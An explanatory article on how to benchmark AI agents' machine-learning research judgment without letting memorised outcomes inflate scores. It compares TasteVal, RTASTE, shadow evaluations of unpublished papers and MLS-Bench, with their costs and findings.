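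If agents learn to expect altered tasks, they can do well by avoiding famous techniques. The test maker can prevent this by mixing in original tasks without marking them, because an agent that always avoids batch normalization will need far more than 2 hours on the originals. Publishing the tasks eventually puts their answers into training data, so the test maker would have to keep some tasks private or continue producing new ones.

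### The missing test for machine learning research

No published benchmark appears to have tested agents at scale on pairs of original and altered machine learning research problems, though some studies come close. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) examines how a language model makes decisions when it adapts neural operators, networks that learn to approximate the solutions of physical equations. Controlled changes to the experimental loop showed that the model started from useful expectations based on the task description and then adjusted its choices in response to results, as a good researcher would. However, the study covers one kind of problem and doesn't alter a task to reverse a famous result.

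Other work suggests that agents depend heavily on what they expect to succeed. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of making code run faster on particular hardware, calls language models "strong prior exploiters and weak open-ended searchers." In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designed networks for 17 tasks with several kinds of data. Its designs improved quickly at first but stopped improving earlier than those of a conventional search program. The full system still had the best result on 11 of the tasks, so good expectations were useful.

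*NatureBench* (2026) examined 900 runs in which agents tried to match results from *Nature* journals. In 41.4 percent of runs, the agent turned the problem into prediction from labeled examples, although most of the papers used other kinds of methods. Agents matched the published result in 37.7 percent of runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper, and in 29.6 percent of runs that used a different one. Agents may have defaulted to familiar methods, but the problems where they used a different family may also have been harder.

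A proper test would need a manageable amount of computing. If each experiment took one GPU-hour, checking 70 pairs would take about 22,400 GPU-hours, less than Kelly and colleagues used to train their yearly models. It would probably be harder to find 70 natural conditions that make a famous technique fail and that nobody has written about.

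## New problems and the knowledge that still carries over

A test maker can also use a problem that nobody has solved, or whose solver hasn't yet released the answer. Models have no outcome knowledge about such a problem, but they have learned which techniques succeeded on thousands of related ones, and they can still use this to decide where to start. For example, a model designing a new kind of network in 2026 will normalize the activations by default, as an engineer would.

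### Eight private tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the eight tasks of TasteVal (October 2026) from scratch and keep them private. No solutions exist online. They also required that nobody could get a high score by naively transferring a solution from a similar problem. This rule excludes tasks an agent could finish just by adding batch normalization, but allows tasks where a published technique works after some adaptation.

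One published sample task, which isn't part of the benchmark, is to pick 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is the trained model's average error across the languages, all weighted equally. The pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share means repeating its text more than four times. Nobody has published the best selection from this pool. But researchers have published extensively on filtering web pages and repeating scarce text, and a model attempting the task will have a good starting point for its experiments if it has learned which of those methods worked.

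Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents to separate research taste from coding ability. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments and reads the results. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs. One monitoring program rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets results or suggests what to try next. Without these checks, the Coder could use its knowledge of what works to improve the Researcher's weak ideas, as a modern coding agent might do for a vintage model.

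For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budgets, at least two on each task. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. The models could search the web during their runs, so both groups could look up what had worked on related problems. This narrows the gap in knowledge but probably doesn't remove it, because a model is trained on far more papers than anyone can read in 16 hours.

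### How the compute multiplier is calculated

Each run gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the full 40 hours for the weaker run and, for the stronger one, only the hours it took to reach that score. The compute multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's.

If a model reaches the final score of the best expert on a task after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If it finishes with a score that the same expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

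This comparison works poorly for models far below or above the experts. Every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, and scoring above the expert's best submission doesn't raise it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of similar age, which can be GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, and then convert the result. For example, if a new model has a multiplier of 1.5 relative to Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 has 1.3 relative to the experts, the new model's multiplier relative to the experts is about 1.95 (1.5 × 1.3).

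Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The final scores were closer, with Opus 5.5 improving on a naive solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert did.

Knowing what worked on related problems might explain some of this lead, although knowing the answers can't. The timing of the lead offers a rough test of this. If a model is already ahead at its first submission, before it has any results, it probably had the advantage before the run began. If the lead grows during the run, the model is also learning from its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had ended earlier, and the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for budgets from 10 to 40 hours. Its relative lead was therefore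 already there after 10 hours and changed little afterward. That fits an advantage it had from the start, but 10 hours is also long enough to learn from several experiments. Newer models also keep improving for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 still improved its solution after 30 hours in 43 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It still had a multiplier of 1.7, so its strength may lie more in choosing what to try than in reading the results carefully.

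The trend over time is similarly ambiguous. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but newer models have usually also been trained on newer papers. Web access should make this difference in training data matter less.

### Combining published parts

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the solutions were. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 submissions from 18 models into four classes:

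- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- *Composed* submissions put published components together in a combination that nobody has published.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* submissions contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best tenth of runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from stronger runs were Composed. The experts didn't invent components either. Their submissions were 20 percent Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified.

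The labels come from a single model, and the standard for Invented is high. Batch normalization might have counted only as Modified in 2015, since researchers already normalized a network's inputs. Finding no inventions in 40 GPU-hours doesn't show that a model could never produce a method as important as batch normalization.

Knowing which parts worked on earlier problems still shortens the search for a combination that works on a new one. Suppose a solution needs a data filter, a training algorithm and a learning rate schedule, with eight published options for each, and an experiment shows a gain only when all three are right. A searcher who knows nothing about the options has to try an average of 256.5 of the 512 combinations. If past results narrow each choice to two options that include the right one, only eight combinations remain, and the search takes 4.5 tests on average. The searcher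 still has to find out which of the eight suits the new task, but earlier research has ruled out the other 504.

Small differences in this knowledge can have a large effect. An expert who can only narrow each choice to three options has 27 combinations left and needs 14 tests. The better-informed model would then have a multiplier of 3.1, even if the expert and the model were equally good at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

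If a model already knew that a published method works, it would be wrong to say that it found the solution without help from past results. The model may still do useful research on the next problem, because the same past results will be available then. Knowing that batch normalization sped up Inception helps a great deal on a task built from the 2015 paper, but a future problem won't have its answer in the training data. The more general knowledge that normalization often helps is useful on both.

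This argument covers only future problems that resemble past ones. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on their tasks has come from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation, and may slow if further gains require new ideas. Their tasks also give quick, reliable scores and need only one GPU, unlike much of the research at leading AI companies.

### Testing every proposal

In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), agents chose what to investigate, whereas in TasteVal the test makers choose the problem. Six models each received seven language-processing papers and their code. The papers had first appeared between August 3 and September 24, 2026, and the study began on October 6, so little follow-up work existed for the agents to find. All seven papers came out after the June 2026 cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, one of the six models.

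Each model worked once alone and once as a team of several copies. For every paper, it proposed five small experiments and set a numerical threshold for each result. It then estimated the probability of passing each threshold and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and 412 produced a result.

Running every experiment avoids the selection of successes that causes publication bias. Overall, 37 percent of the experiments passed their thresholds. The agents' first choices passed 47 percent of the time and their last choices 29 percent, so a record of only the first choices would have made their ideas look more reliable than they were.

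Passing is an imperfect measure of how good an idea is, because the agents set their own thresholds. Among experiments that the auditors judged sound, 25 percent of those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, compared with 52 percent of those from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But the two GPT models set stricter tests and more often proposed something that wasn't an obvious next step.

Kanke scored the forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while a baseline that assigned every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers scored 0.240. The agents therefore had some ability to predict results that nobody had published.

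Part of the 0.048 improvement could come from noticing how strict each test was. Among the sound experiments, 45 percent of those with a plain threshold passed, compared with 22 percent of those that applied the threshold to one end of a confidence interval, which is harder to satisfy. A forecaster who used only the form of the test would improve the score by about 0.01, so most of the improvement probably comes from something else.

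The agents' own research doesn't seem to be the main source of the knowledge behind their forecasts. Kanke gave a fresh copy of each model only the paper and the five descriptions, with no search tool, and it forecast about as well. The agents were better by 0.006, with a 95 percent interval from 0.009 worse to 0.021 better. The knowledge they needed was mostly in the paper, the descriptions or what the model had learned in training. However, each description had to be complete enough for another agent to run the experiment, so the fresh copy received much of what the first agent knew.

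The rankings were less impressive. The agents' top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favorite in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The agents' rankings were better than this method by 3 percentage points (95 percent interval −8 to +15).

Some follow-up experiments are also obvious from a new paper itself. Kanke had the models list obvious next experiments from the paper alone, and 44 percent of the proposals matched something on these lists. For one paper, the four larger models listed the same check first in all eight of their runs. The auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

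All of these judgments came from language models. The auditors saw the results before rating an experiment's value, and two of the three were also among the models being tested. No human researchers ranked the experiments, so it is unclear whether a person would have chosen better.

### Questions from unpublished papers

A test maker can get expert human judgment on a new problem by using the question from a paper that its researchers have written but not yet made public. The agent works on the question and writes its own paper, which the researchers grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their study used two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference.

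One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm, without knowing the correct answers, when a network that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPUs and web access for each question. The authors gave its papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

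The agents completed nearly all of the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. General knowledge of the field was evidently enough to find a reasonable starting point. The agents had trouble when early experiments failed. On the alarm question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. The author who reviewed it called that conclusion "a huge leap".

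Knowing the outcome could have hidden this weakness. In the search model, an agent that starts out 90 percent sure of a method still favors it after one negative result and looks for a fault in the test. If the alarm question had come from a well-known paper, the agent might have kept to the right approach for the same reason, and its score would have overstated its judgment.

Opus 4.8 did much better on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to the best experts. One likely reason is that a TasteVal task returns a score for every submission, whereas an open question leaves the agent to decide what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method and validation scores on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four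 tasks, and the experts hadn't faced the harder version.

Shadow evaluations can also reveal part of the research direction. Kirgis and colleagues say that the authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths. But the question about personality traits required methods that change the weights and described the main alternative as flawed. The alarm question listed four useful properties of the network and included a warning that a detector ignoring them would be "leaving signal on the table". The authors had also considered their work good enough to submit, so there is still some selection for successes.

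The graders had spent months answering the same question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the paper. They might have undervalued a good solution because it differed from theirs, which can also happen when solutions are scored by how well they match a published method. This probably didn't determine the outcome in these two cases, because automated reviewers raised many of the same objections and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on the alarm question. Still, the study covers only two questions, and stronger models have come out since.

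### Supplying the best known methods

A test maker can give past successes to every agent instead of trying to hide them. In *MLS-Bench* (May 2026), each task comes with working code for at least three strong published methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. Web search is off. An agent is unlikely to win by remembering a known method, because it has to beat the methods it was given.

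On each measure, the worst supplied method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The strongest human method on each task averages 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods win on different measures. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 and beat the human average in two of the 12 research areas, robotics and optimization. The other four agents scored between 23.2 and 34.9. These are early-2026 models, and each had only three tests per task, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

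Giving the agents more knowledge of the literature, through web search, detailed explanations of the supplied methods or textbook theory, produced modest gains at best. Letting them revise their methods after a few tests helped at least as much. This is consistent with the search model, in which the last bits of information save the least time.

One task was to design a new way of normalizing activations in a network that predicts how a simulated robot will respond to its actions. Qwen 3.6 Plus blended two of the supplied methods and let the network learn the proportions. The experts who reviewed the attempts saw little novelty in this, but it gave the clearest improvement among the five agents' attempts. GPT-5.4's attempt was the most unusual. It combined techniques from two other areas but gave no consistent improvement. The experts found that agents generally recombined the supplied methods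 and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare and usually came without a reason to expect them to help.

Outcome knowledge can return as a test of this kind gets older. A test built in 2014 with the best available versions of Inception would have measured invention fairly for about a year. A model trained after the batch normalization paper could have won by remembering it. The test makers would have to keep adding new methods to the supplied code.

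### What each design removes and costs

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, describes the basic trade-off. Open problems have no finished human study to grade against, so someone has to judge the research directly, and a paper can seem sound even if its experiments never ran as described. The four tests handle this difficulty in different ways.

| Test | Is the answer available? | Is the direction available? | Does selection of successes remain? | Main costs |
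|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | No | Partly, from related work | A little, since every task allows a large improvement | Expert runs, and outsiders can't check the tasks |
| rTaste, by Kanke | No | Partly, since a new paper suggests follow-ups | Hardly, since nearly every proposal ran | No human judgment of the results |
| Shadow evaluation, by Kirgis and colleagues | No | Partly, from the wording of the question | Yes, since the authors submitted their work | Days of expert time for each paper |
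| *MLS-Bench* | Every agent gets the best known methods | Yes, from the same methods | Yes, but the agent has to beat the successes | About 705 GPU-hours to run every task once, and regular updates |

Comparison with human experts is expensive. An expert's run on TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, or about $219,000 for all 24 runs, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. In rTaste, proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team. At those rates, the whole study cost roughly $1,600, excluding the models that judged the results.

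The tests also differ in how long they stay usable. Jaffe and Sherburn can reuse their tasks and the experts' results with each new model, as long as nobody leaks the tasks or trains on records of the runs. Kanke has published all 415 experiments and their outcomes, so later models may learn them, but repeating the study with newer papers would take few resources. Shadow evaluations need new papers and willing authors each time. The paper on personality traits is already public, so for any model trained on it, the same question would be a rediscovery task.
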